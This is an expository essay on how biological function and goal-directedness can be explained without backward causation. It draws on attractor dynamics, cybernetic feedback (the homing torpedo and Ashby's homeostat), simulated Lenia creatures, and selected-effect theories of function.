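# Biological function without backward causation: grounding purpose in present dynamical stability

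## The problem of purpose in nature, and the terms needed to treat it

The function of a part of a living thing is what the part is for, as opposed to whatever else it does. A human heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise and adds about 300 grams to the body's weight, but only pumping is its function. Biologists have long relied on such statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives examples from William Harvey's claim in 1616 that the heart's chief function is to send blood out through the arteries to recent arguments over whether the first feathers served for display or warmth. Philosophers call explanations by purpose *teleological*, from the Greek *telos*, an end. They have disagreed since antiquity about what could make such explanations true of things nobody designed.

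### A later effect that seems to explain an earlier fact

The sentence "the heart beats in order to circulate blood" explains the heartbeat by the circulation of blood. But the heart contracts first, and the contraction then moves the blood. Read as an ordinary causal explanation, the sentence has a later event causing an earlier one, which is backward causation. Saying that animals have hearts in order to circulate blood raises the same problem, except that the earlier fact is the existence of the organ.

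Even if we accepted backward causation, it would not explain goal-directed behaviour, because the goal may never be reached. Big Questions Online's *Do We Need Purposes in Biology?* describes a cat killing a bird that is about to eat a worm. The bird was after the worm, but the meal never took place, so it could not have caused the bird to hop towards the worm, even backwards in time. Whatever did cause the hop must already have been present when the bird moved.

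A purpose can explain a human action without backward causation because the person anticipates the result before acting. Teufel (2025), in *Kant and Teleology*, gives the example of a person who presses a button on the remote control because that will bring the game on. The anticipation of the game comes before the pressing and causes it. A heart anticipates nothing, so its purpose cannot be explained in the same way. The traditional solution was that God anticipated circulation when he made the heart. But, as Teufel recounts, appeals to God fell out of favour in science and philosophy in the early modern era, and the puzzle about hearts returned.

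In a 1988 essay, which Junger (1993) reproduces in part in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed four usual objections to teleological language: that it brings unverifiable theology or metaphysics into science, that it demands special explanations for living things beyond physics and chemistry, that it makes future goals the causes of current events, and that it credits organs and simple organisms with human intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the four problems as vital forces, backward causation, conflict with mechanism, and the attribution of minds to things that have none, and it traces the conflict with mechanism to the first two. Mayr thought that biologists could meet all these objections, and that they would lose a good deal if they had to stop talking about goals. The objection about backward causation is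 the most important to press, because if some ordinary past or present fact makes it true that the heart is for pumping, there is no need for backward causation, a vital force or a hidden mind.

The modern dispute goes back to Aristotle and Kant. In the *Physics*, Aristotle counted "that for the sake of which" a thing happens as one of four kinds of cause, along with its matter, its form and the source of the change. A man walks for the sake of health, for example, so health is a cause of his walking. Aristotle also considered the objection that rain falls of necessity, not to make the corn grow, and that the rest of nature may be no different. He replied that chance results are rare, whereas natural ones come about always or for the most part, and that purpose does not require a deliberating agent. The second claim has held up much better than the appeal to regularity, which is weak because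 a stone dropped into a well reaches the bottom just as regularly as an acorn becomes an oak.

Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) distinguishes organisms as "natural purposes", things that are both cause and effect of themselves. A tree makes its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so stripping them repeatedly will kill it. In a watch, one wheel moves another, but no wheel makes another or replaces a missing one. Kant treated the idea of a natural purpose as a guide for investigating organisms, not as proof that purposes really operate in them. He also thought that no human being could hope to understand even a blade of grass through mechanical causes alone. Much of the later debate concerns whether one can accept his description of organisms while rejecting this limit on mechanical explanation.

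### What a part is for, and what behaviour aims at

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) distinguishes what something is for, its function, from what it is aiming at, its goal. Philosophers treated the two questions together for a long time. Functions belong to parts and processes, while goal-directedness is the tendency of a whole system's behaviour to reach or keep some state despite disturbances. We can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything that could reach or miss a goal. A swallow flying south does have a goal, which is to reach its destination.

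The goal and the function of a single behaviour can differ. Freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, which an experimenter can check with lamps, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators. The distinction still holds, because light steers the plankton, and they could keep following a lamp in a tank where doing so gave them no protection.

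The philosopher Ernest Nagel identified two marks of goal-directedness. The system can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes, and it adjusts internally to stay on course when disturbed. Okasha doubts that these marks pick out a single kind of thing, since explaining how a tadpole becomes a frog has little in common with explaining how a salmon finds its home stream, and people are prone to see intention where there is none. This doubt is fair, but it does not undermine the more modest claim that some systems reliably return to, or arrive at, a particular state, and that one can ask how.

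### Three tests for a theory of function

Philosophers usually judge a theory of function by three criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them canonical but notes that not everyone accepts them.

- **Explanation.** To say that the heart is for pumping blood should explain something, in most versions why animals have hearts at all. A theory on which functions were a mere label for effects that we happen to like would fail here.
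- **Lucky benefit.** Noses hold up glasses, and their owners are better off for it, but noses are not for holding up glasses. The theory has to separate functions from useful accidents.
- **Malfunction.** A heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may pump too little blood to keep its owner alive. It is still for pumping, and that is why a surgeon calls it defective. Malfunction in this sense is the failure of a part to do what it is for, while it keeps its function.

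These demands are hard to meet together. A theorist who identifies a part's function with what the part does now will struggle to explain how a defective heart can have a function it doesn't perform. One who appeals to the past can explain this easily, but must then explain how the past bears on an organ that is beating today. The philosopher Robert Cummins rejects the demand about malfunction, and holds that a heart unable to circulate the blood lacks that function.

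The third demand introduces a *norm*, a standard by which a process can succeed or fail. Physics contains no obvious norms, and nothing in it makes a planet's orbit a success or a failure.

### States, attractors and basins

A little mathematics removes some of the mystery from "the system tends towards X". The *state* of a system is what one needs to know about it now to predict, using a law, what it will do next. A *trajectory* is the path the state follows over time, and a *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the state off that path.

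Picture a dish with two hollows and a ridge between them. The dish is full of thick syrup, and a ball creeps through the syrup so slowly that it carries no momentum, so its position is its whole state. Call the position $x$, with the top of the ridge at 0 and the bottoms of the hollows at −1 and 1. A simple law for such a ball is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r x - x^3$$

where the left side is the ball's velocity and $r$ is a number that depends on the shape of the dish. With $r = 1$ the law gives these values:

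| Position now | Velocity now | Where the ball ends up |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1.875 | −1 |
| −0.2 | −0.192 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, unless something touches it |
| 0.2 | +0.192 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −1.875 | 1 |

An *attractor* is a state, or a cycle of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances. This dish has two, at −1 and at 1. The ball can also rest on top of the ridge, but that position is not an attractor because the slightest touch sends the ball away for good. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up at that attractor. Here, the basin of the attractor at 1 contains every positive position, and the basin of the attractor at −1 contains every negative one. A ball knocked from 1 to 0.2 therefore returns to 1, but if it is knocked to −0.2, it settles at −1. A healthy heart's rhythm is an example of a cyclic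 attractor, since the heart returns to it after missing a beat.

The ball at 0.2 is moving towards 1, but its velocity depends only on its current position and the law. Its future position does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation. If someone slides a card into the syrup at 0.6, the ball stops there, but until it touches the card it moves exactly as it would have without one. Arriving at 1 therefore contributes nothing to the motion, since the motion up to the card is the same whether or not the ball arrives. The claim that the ball "tends towards 1" is about the present. It means that from this state, under this law, the trajectory ends at 1 if nothing interferes. This was also true of the ball that the card stopped. In the same sense, the bird was heading for the worm when the cat arrived. Where the law includes chance, the present fixes only the odds of each outcome, but the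 future still has no effect on the motion.

So tendencies need no future causes, but they are not yet purposes. Nagel added a further condition for goal-directedness to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, though Okasha finds the condition obscure. Mayr, in passages that Junger reproduces, also excluded a stone falling down a well and hot iron cooling to room temperature, because each reaches its end through physical law alone. He held that a real goal requires a program, chiefly a genetic one, that encodes the end. The program exists before the process starts, so nothing has to act from the future. Okasha replies that calling the genome a program is at best a metaphor, because a genome reacts to its surroundings far too much to be a fixed set of instructions.

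The equation also contains no norm that makes 1 the right hollow and −1 the wrong one, so a ball that ends up at −1 has not failed at anything. Grounding function in dynamical stability therefore requires something more than an attractor.

### The ball at rest and the whirlpool

One candidate for the addition starts from a difference between two kinds of stability. A ball at rest at the bottom of a bowl is at equilibrium, and it will stay there without any flow of energy or matter. A whirlpool over a bath drain, with the tap running, is also stable. If you stir it with a finger, it forms again, even though the water in it is replaced every few seconds. But if you plug the drain, friction soon stops it. The whirlpool is *far from equilibrium*, which means that it lasts only while energy or matter keeps flowing through it.

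The equation roughly illustrates this case but does not model the fluid accurately. Let $x$ now be the speed of the spin, positive in one direction and negative in the other, and let $r$ be the strength of whatever drives the spin, minus the drag of friction. While the water runs, $r$ is positive and a steady spin is an attractor. With the plug in, friction exceeds the drive, so $r$ becomes negative and the only attractor left is $x = 0$, where the water is still. Cutting off the flow therefore removes the spinning attractor, whereas a disturbance only moves the state among existing attractors. In the dish of syrup, by contrast, $r$ depended on the shape of the metal, which needs no supply.

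An organism, like a whirlpool, cannot last if it is sealed off from its surroundings. Unlike a whirlpool, which does not keep its own water flowing, an animal finds food, breathes, and repairs the organs it uses to do these things. In this kind of self-maintenance, a process helps produce the conditions it needs to continue, so the system has something to lose if it is inactive.

### Three theories of function

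According to the *etiological theory*, a part's function is the past effect that explains why the part is there. In the main version, the explanation is natural selection, so hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts, by pumping, helped their owners leave descendants. According to the *systemic theory*, a part's function is its contribution to a capacity of the system containing it, such as the heart's contribution to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen to its tissues. According to the *organizational theory*, a part's function is its contribution to a self-maintaining system that in turn maintains the part. The heart keeps the animal alive, and the blood it pumps feeds the heart muscle.

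None of these theories needs backward causation, but they avoid it in different ways. Etiological theorists explain the heart's presence by the circulation that hearts produced in ancestors, rather than by today's circulation. Systemic theorists set aside the question of why the heart is there and explain what the body can do. Organizational theorists point to the blood that reached the heart muscle a moment ago and made the present beat possible. This is the same kind of loop as in Kant's example of the tree. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends the view that the loop is a real causal arrangement in nature that science can study, whereas Kant had found a conflict between mechanism and purpose.

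Examining a normal heart cannot settle which theory is right, because the heart has the right ancestry, the right role and the right place in a living body. More unusual systems can have some of these features without the others. A homing torpedo pursues a target but maintains nothing. If an exact duplicate of an animal formed by accident, it would have a beating heart but no ancestors. A candle flame keeps itself burning, though few people would say that its parts have functions. A honeybee's sting can kill the bee that uses it. Training gives artificial agents something like a history of selection, but it is far from clear that they do anything to keep themselves in existence.

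## The homing torpedo: goals as states held stable by feedback

A homing torpedo can hit a ship that changes course after the launch. A sensor picks up signals from the ship, and whenever these show that the torpedo is pointing too far left, the rudder turns it right. Every step is ordinary cause and effect, yet "going for the ship" describes the torpedo about as well as "going for the seal" describes a shark.

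In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow took machines like this as their model for purpose in general. Their paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think about systems that act to close the gap between a current state and an intended one.

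### Purpose as control by error

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only what goes into an object and what comes out of it. They called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague but still thought the distinction useful. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement has no final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it fires just as well at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism differs from both because seeking the target is part of how the machine itself works.

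Negative feedback makes this possible. Engineers sometimes call any return of a machine's output to its input "feedback", even when it amplifies the original signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for cases in which the remaining error controls the behaviour, so that signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. They redefined "teleological" behaviour as purposeful behaviour controlled in this way.

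This definition requires no cause in the future. The rudder turns in response to the current error, the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction from which the signals are arriving. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people defined it to include a cause that comes after its effect, and that scientists had then rejected the useful idea of purpose along with that definition.

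Prediction doesn't require backward causation either, though it looks like a harder case. A cat chasing a mouse extrapolates from the mouse's movements so far and runs towards where it expects the mouse to be. If the mouse suddenly turns, the cat briefly heads for a place the mouse will never reach. That could not happen if the mouse's actual future position were guiding the cat.

Some purposeful behaviour involves no feedback while it is happening. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for information about the frog's movements to reach the snake's muscles in time. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful but without feedback, though they held that some signal from the goal must direct such behaviour at some point. Okasha reports that Mayr, who traced goal-directedness to a program, held that feedback only makes such processes more precise. The snake's strike gives some support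 to this claim about feedback, because it is aimed at the frog but nothing corrects it once it has begun.

### Correction that overshoots

Suppose a device moves in steps, and at each step corrects a fraction $k$ of its error $e$. The next error is then

$$e_{\text{next}} = e - ke = (1-k)\,e$$

If the device starts 8 units to the right of its target, and negative numbers mean that it is to the left, different values of $k$ give these results:

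| $k$ | Error at start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 |
| 2.2 | 8 | −9.6 | 11.52 | −13.824 |
| −0.5 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 |

After $n$ steps the error is $8(1-k)^n$, which shrinks towards zero only if $1-k$ is between −1 and 1, so $k$ must be between 0 and 2. If $k$ is between 1 and 2, the device overshoots every time, but by less and less. If $k$ is above 2, it overshoots by more each time, and if $k$ is negative, it steers the wrong way.

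An engineer could determine $k$ from the wiring before the device had moved. Success, in the sense of a tendency to close in on the target if nothing interferes, is therefore a present property of the loop. For $k$ between 0 and 2, zero error is an attractor whether or not a particular torpedo ever reaches it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. These patients show no obvious trouble at rest. But when a doctor asks one to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings to and fro, and the swings widen as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. A machine that chases a moving light can fail in the same way. If it overshoots badly, it receives a stronger signal from the other side and swings back too far, and after a few rounds it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues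 guessed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in voluntary movement. Their guess rests on outward resemblance, however, and a delay in the signal can make the swings grow just as an excessive correction can.

### Ashby's homeostat

Somebody had to connect the torpedo's sensor to its rudder the right way round. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a system might find the right connections for itself.

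Ashby first had to define what made connections right. An animal has *essential variables*, quantities that must stay within certain limits for it to live, and he called behaviour adaptive if it keeps them there. Blood sugar, for example, should stay between roughly 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it falls too low, adrenaline makes the liver release glucose, and if it rises too high, insulin makes the liver remove glucose. The definition also covers learned behaviour. A kitten may walk into a fire or sit too far away to get warm, but an experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up.

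Ashby then built a machine, the homeostat, to show how a system could change from the kitten's condition to the cat's. It works as follows:

1. Four units each carry a magnet on a pivot. The further a magnet turns from its central position, the stronger the current that its unit sends to the other three.
2. These currents push the other magnets, whose movements change the currents in turn. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the magnets either settle at the centre or swing away from it faster and faster.
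3. If a magnet swings about 45 degrees off centre, a relay closes and a rotary switch moves to its next position, which changes the connections. Ashby took the values for the switches from a table of random numbers. Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 combinations.
4. If the new connections also fail, the switch moves on again. Once a combination brings the magnet back, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is.

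A setting that drives a magnet past the limit triggers its own replacement, so the machine keeps changing settings until one holds the magnets within the limit. It does this without any description of a good setting. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*. Di Paolo (2006), in *Ultrastability*, describes it as having two feedbacks, one between the organism and its surroundings and another that runs through the essential variables to the settings that govern the first.

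In the simplest test, Ashby used one unit that acted on itself, and reversed its connection by hand. The magnet moved away from the centre, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth brought the magnet back. In terms of the table above, he had turned a positive $k$ into a negative one, and the machine drew new values until it had a usable $k$ again. In another test he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The machine became unstable, then found new settings that held it steady. These settings depended on the fibre, so the machine became unstable again when he removed it.

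If a mechanic connects an ordinary automatic pilot backwards to the ailerons, the flaps that control an aircraft's roll, it will increase every roll until the aircraft crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would also increase the roll at first, but the growing roll would soon trigger its second feedback, which would keep changing the homeostat's settings until one change levelled the wings.

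Ashby trained his machine. He decided that when he moved one magnet, a second should move the opposite way. Each time it didn't, he punished the machine by forcing a third magnet past its limit. After two punishments, the machine responded correctly from then on. He compared its behavior with an experiment by Marina, who had cut two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye and re-attached them crosswise. After the wound healed, both eyes still moved together.

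Ashby argued that brains must work like this, given that animals adapt by trial and error and that each new trial is only different from the last, not better. His argument depends heavily on that last assumption, which would not hold for an animal that learned from its near misses. Blind search is also slow in large systems. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle ran the original design inside a simulated robot, and adding units made the search take longer.

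### Persistence, plasticity and the choice of a goal

In 1950, Sommerhoff wanted a single account of goal-directedness that would hold for people, organisms without intentions and machines. Nagel approved of this aim. His two marks of goal-directedness are *plasticity* (many starting points and routes lead to the goal) and *persistence* (internal adjustments keep the system on course). Okasha reports Nagel's standard example, in which thirst, sweating and the kidneys together keep the water content of human blood near 90 per cent. The torpedo has both marks, since it can start from any bearing and correct for a cross-current.

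Some psychologists had taken persistence as a mark of life. William McDougall pointed out that a billiard ball stays wherever it stops after a push, whereas a guinea pig on a lawn runs back to its hole and goes round any obstacle. Ashby, who quotes the passage, thought it a very clear description of a stable system. Even a detour, which would look clever in an animal, needs no foresight. If the parts of a machine block the direct way back to its resting state, it may first move away from that state and then return by another route.

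The tests are less good at identifying which goal a system has. A torpedo that follows the noise of a ship will also follow a decoy that makes the same noise. Its goal might be the ship, the noise, or a collision with whatever is loudest, and it shows persistence and plasticity with respect to all of these. Okasha thinks behaviour always leaves the goal heavily underdetermined in this way. Testing in other conditions narrows the possibilities but still leaves more than one. The decoy, for example, shows that the torpedo does not respond to ships as such.

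Okasha also observes that people often pursue a goal briefly and then drop it. They show little persistence, yet their behaviour is surely goal-directed. An attractor theorist can reply that attractors may also come and go. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as transient attractors in the continuing exchange between an organism's senses and its movements. A person who gives up on a crossword then resembles a system whose attractor has disappeared, rather than one that has failed to return to it. But the theorist must then explain how to tell, without appealing to the person's intentions, whether she abandoned the goal or fell short of it.

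### A stream that has dried up

Okasha challenges definitions of goals based on feedback alone with the case of a salmon swimming towards a home stream that no longer exists. The salmon's goal is to reach the stream, but it receives no signals from it and will never arrive. A torpedo launched into a sea with no target raises the same problem.

Part of the difficulty disappears if a goal is a state rather than an object. A thermostat's goal is a temperature, and according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, the thermostat's setting determines that temperature. If the boiler breaks down in January, the room may never reach 20 degrees, but the dial is still set to 20 and the thermostat still switches according to the difference between that setting and the room's temperature. The setting is a present fact about the device, whether or not the room ever reaches it. The salmon might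 likewise carry some trace of its home stream and steer by comparing the surrounding water with that trace.

Okasha finds this sort of reply the most promising. On his version, goal-directed systems have an inner state that represents the goal, consciously or not, and helps to produce the behaviour. He is less sure that this covers a tadpole turning into a frog, since the genes would then have to represent the frog. Accepting the reply also means giving up the original method of Rosenblueth and colleagues, which was to define purpose from the outside. The empty sea remains a problem too, because a torpedo that only turns towards noise contains no separate record of a ship. If there is no noise, it is hard to say what its goal is.

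### Does the definition go round in a circle?

The definitions in the 1943 paper are also open to the complaint that they are circular. The paper defines teleological behaviour as purpose controlled by feedback, feedback as control by the margin of error, and error as the distance from a goal. It then defines the goal as the end state that someone interprets as the purpose, so a reader who did not already know what a goal was could not learn it from these definitions.

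It is possible to get out of the circle by describing the loop without the word "goal". Let $x$ be the quantity under control, such as a position or a temperature, and let the law be

$$x_{\text{next}} = x - k(x - T)$$

where $T$ is simply a number in the law. An engineer who does not know $T$ can start the system from several positions and record where it settles. If $k$ is between 0 and 2, it always settles at $T$. The engineer can then call $T$ the goal, having found it without asking anybody's purpose.

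But this repair also gives a goal to a ball in a bowl. A ball pushed up the side rolls back to the bottom, so an observer using the same procedure would identify the bottom as its goal. To exclude such cases, Nagel added a condition that he took from Sommerhoff and called *orthogonality*. It requires, roughly, that the disturbance and the compensating change be able to vary independently. A person can lose water while the kidneys fail to respond, whereas the slope of a bowl fixes the force on a displaced ball. The condition helps, but it is hard to say how much independence is enough, since a perfectly reliable thermostat would tie its response to the temperature just as tightly. According to Okasha, no version of this approach has excluded the ball, picked out a unique goal and allowed for missing goals all at once.

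### Heylighen's answer: attractors that need a supply

Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, counts an attractor as a goal only if it belongs to a system far from equilibrium, so that it lasts only while energy or matter flows through. Plasticity and persistence then follow from the shape of the basin of attraction. Many starting points lead to the same end because they lie in the same basin, and the system automatically compensates for any disturbance too small to push it out.

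Heylighen and C. Joslyn explain the intuition behind the restriction in an entry on Principia Cybernetica Web. A stable system, such as a ball in a bowl, returns to equilibrium without effort, but a goal-directed system has to do work to hold a state that would not otherwise last. A room at 20 degrees in winter is such a state, because it cools when the fuel runs out. A missile chasing an aircraft also fits if its goal is a small distance from the moving target, because it must keep changing course to stay close.

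The restriction excludes the ball but still admits the whirlpool over the drain, and few people would say a whirlpool has a goal. Heylighen does require attractors with "the necessary degree of resilience", and he expects these to arise in networks of chemical reactions that produce their own ingredients. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) uses a mathematical theory of such networks to state when they can maintain themselves, because simpler self-producing sets of chemicals tend to be too unstable and too dependent on their environment. This shifts the emphasis from energy flow to self-maintenance, which a candle flame illustrates more simply.

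### Creatures without energy

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, argue that the restriction excludes too much. They studied Lenia, a computer simulation in which every cell of a grid holds a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the simulation computes a weighted average of the numbers around each cell, and a fixed rule uses that average to determine whether the cell's number grows or decays. Under some rules and starting patterns, active cells form a blob, called a creature by researchers, that keeps its shape and glides across the grid.

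Cool and colleagues hid parts of the grid. A cell near a hidden region left the hidden cells out of its average and gave more weight to the rest. They tested four creatures in ten layouts, starting each from the centre in 360 directions and running it for 2,000 steps. They counted a creature as dead when its total activity almost vanished, and as recovered when its mix of cell values returned to its normal range.

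Three of the creatures tended to avoid the hidden regions, although no rule specifies avoidance. The best survivor turned left when a region came within range on its front right. Another sometimes collapsed into a pulsating blob and then moved away in the opposite direction, and a third often slid along the edges. The fourth died when it met a hidden region. Cool and colleagues call the avoidance "agnosiophobia", fear of the unknown, but they attribute it to the same dynamics that maintain the creatures' shape, not to any explicit representation of danger.

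To find the cause, Cool and colleagues hid a patch three cells square at each point of each creature's body in turn. Hiding a patch on one flank made the creature turn toward the other side. The points that produced large turns lay next to points where hiding a patch killed the creature or destroyed its form. Large turns happened only when the creature was heavily distorted and recovered slowly, though many slow recoveries produced hardly any turn. In the creature that fared worst, the lethal points ran along most of the front, so a hidden region usually killed it before it could turn.

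A Lenia creature's attractor fixes its shape but not its heading, and the creature is in equally good condition whichever way it faces. If a disturbance pushes it close to the edge of its basin, it may recover its shape but face a different way. The new heading leads away from the hidden region, but this doesn't follow from the attractor fixing the creature's shape, and Cool and colleagues accept that it could have been otherwise. They cannot yet predict from a rule whether its creatures will behave like this, and they tried only one kind of disturbance at one scale.

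Lenia's rules contain no obvious counterpart of energy. The computer needs electricity, but electricity is not part of the rules that keep the creature in shape. By Heylighen's definition, the creatures therefore have no goals, however well they recover. Cool and colleagues instead suggest ranking systems by the complexity of their attractors, on a single scale that includes the ball in the bowl. The experiment is good evidence that recovery and avoidance do not depend on energy flow. It is less clear evidence of goals, because someone who thinks that the ball merely rolls downhill can say that the creatures do the same in a far more complicated landscape.

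### Norms as states that something restores

A scale of complexity also doesn't determine when a system has gone *wrong*. Bauer (2015), in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations*, addresses this question directly, setting functions aside. When people judge that someone has wrongly blocked a fire exit, the judgement gives them a reason to clear it. Some physical systems are corrected in a similar way without anyone making a judgement. They have a neutral state, and when they leave it, something brings them back.

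Bauer separates two ways of keeping a system near a state. A preventative constraint stops the system from leaving, but has no influence once it has left. A counteractive constraint lets the system leave and then returns it. In his model, a system in state α is equally likely to stay there or to move to β or γ. From β it could in principle move to another state, δ, but the counteractive constraint removes every option except returning to α. The system keeps leaving α and returning, so it spends more time there than in any other state. Bauer calls α the norm. Being in β is incorrect in the sense that it makes the system liable to correction.

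Sweating is a constraint of this kind, because it cools the body after it heats up rather than preventing the heating. For Bauer, this cooling mechanism makes overheating incorrect. The danger of overheating helps explain why animals have the mechanism, but it doesn't create the norm. Similarly, a flatworm in the open is in an incorrect state because its light-sensing cells will drive it back under cover, not because something may eat it. A population can also have a norm. If some process restores an equal ratio of males to females, a population with too many males is off its norm, though no individual male is in an incorrect state.

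This gives "too hot" a physical meaning without backward causation or history. But the same account seems to apply to a ball in a bowl. A ball at rest doesn't quite match Bauer's model, because it has no tendency to leave the bottom. On a shaking table, though, it keeps leaving the bottom and the slope keeps bringing it back. If that makes the side of the bowl an incorrect place for the ball, then "incorrect" means very little.

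A more serious difficulty is that the theory bases its norms on working mechanisms, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with broken ones. Bauer accepts that if someone disabled the flatworm's light response, being in the open would no longer be incorrect for it. The same reasoning applies to the patient with the glass. Once his corrections make the swings grow, the loop no longer restores his hand to its path, so that loop supplies no norm by which the hand is off course, even though this is just when we want to say that something has failed.

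Ashby's second feedback suggests a partial solution. In the wrongly connected automatic pilot, nothing counteracts the bad connection, so only the designer's intentions make it a mistake. In the homeostat, a bad connection drives a magnet past its limit, and the machine then replaces the connection. Because the connections are subject to correction, they can be incorrect by Bauer's test. An animal that heals has many such layers of correction. But Ashby chose the limits at which the homeostat resets itself, whereas the corresponding limits in an animal are those of survival, which nobody chose. And if the homeostat's resetting switch jams, nothing corrects the switch, so again only the designer's intentions make this a fault.

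### Direction from outside

Babcock and McShea argue that a goal-directed system gets its direction from outside. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes their theory, the system sits inside a larger "field" that directs its activity without wholly determining it. In an embryo, for example, the activity of certain genes varies from one region to another, and this gradient guides the cells there. For the torpedo, the field would be the noise spreading out from the ship. The torpedo can get back on course from almost anywhere because the noise reaches it wherever it drifts.

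García-Valdecasas objected in 2025 that field theory is too permissive to make sense of purpose in biology. A ball in a bowl seems to meet its conditions, since gravity extends over the whole bowl and directs the ball from wherever it is. A field also doesn't determine the direction by itself. The same lamp attracts a moth and drives a flatworm under a stone, so the difference between their goals must lie in the animals. Field theorists can reply that they never claimed that fields determine everything, but then they leave the choice of goal to the animal.

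### Who set the target?

Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that its seeking is part of how it works. Philosophers usually call a purpose intrinsic if it arises from a system's own organization and extrinsic if a designer or user gives it to the system. In that sense the torpedo's purpose is extrinsic, because engineers decided what it should seek. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that cybernetics blurred this difference by using an "artifact model" of purpose. Drawing on philosophers who criticized cybernetics in the mid-twentieth century, he holds that a goal must originate in the agent that has it, and that organisms, unlike torpedoes, are agents.

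Feedback can still explain how a system stays on course, even if the criticism is right that staying on course is not enough for having a goal of one's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later supporters of cybernetics used feedback to explain how organisms behave purposefully, and natural selection to explain why organisms with such feedback exist. On this view, selection among an animal's ancestors produced its feedback mechanisms, as engineers produced the torpedo's.

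## The heart: functions as effects selected in the past

If natural selection took the place of an engineer in producing an animal's feedback mechanisms, the animal's ancestry may also determine what its other parts are for. The heart is the usual example. According to the etiological theory, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping by earlier hearts helps explain why animals have hearts today and the noise they made does not.

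### Wright's formula

Larry Wright, who used plankton to separate goals from functions, proposed the modern form of this idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula in two clauses. The function of X is Z if

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping passes both tests. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, and the blood moves because the heart is there. Thumping passes only the second, since it results from the heart being there but doesn't explain why the heart is there. The second test excludes cases like a stone on a river bed. The stone is there because it sinks in water, but its sinking is not a consequence of its lying there.

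Wright meant the formula to apply to tools as well as organs, and this breadth left it open to counterexamples, which Christopher Boorse supplied in 1976. In one, a scientist builds a laser and feeds it chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose splits, and the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The release of gas is a consequence of the split, and it is also why the split is still there, since he would otherwise have repaired it. By Wright's formula, releasing gas is therefore the function of the split. In another case, obesity keeps a man from exercising, and he stays obese because he does not exercise. By the same formula, preventing exercise would be the function of his obesity.

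In both cases an effect keeps its own cause in place, but that is not enough to make the effect a function. Wright had not said what kind of process the word "because" in his formula referred to, and later etiological theorists repaired the formula by specifying one.

### Copies of earlier hearts

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander appealed to natural selection to define function. In *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues compare the two definitions. For Millikan, an item has the function of doing F if it was copied, directly or through other copies, from earlier items that did F partly because of the copied properties, and if it exists because they did F. For Neander, an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did to increase the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their reproductive success, counting effects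 on relatives), provided that this caused selection to favour the genes for the organ.

Neither definition gives a function to the split in the hose, because the split is not a copy of earlier splits that multiplied because they released gas. García-Valdecasas and Deacon reject the selected effects theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, but they call it the most widely accepted etiological account in biology.

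The heart's thump has no selected function, even though earlier hearts thumped too and the animals that had them did well. Selection works on differences between animals, and the difference that mattered was in pumping. If one animal's heart had pumped strongly in silence while another's had thumped loudly and moved little blood, the first animal would have left more offspring. The thump was a by-product of pumping, as were the pressure waves that a beating heart produces, which *Rethinking Biological Functions* uses as its example of an effect without a selected function.

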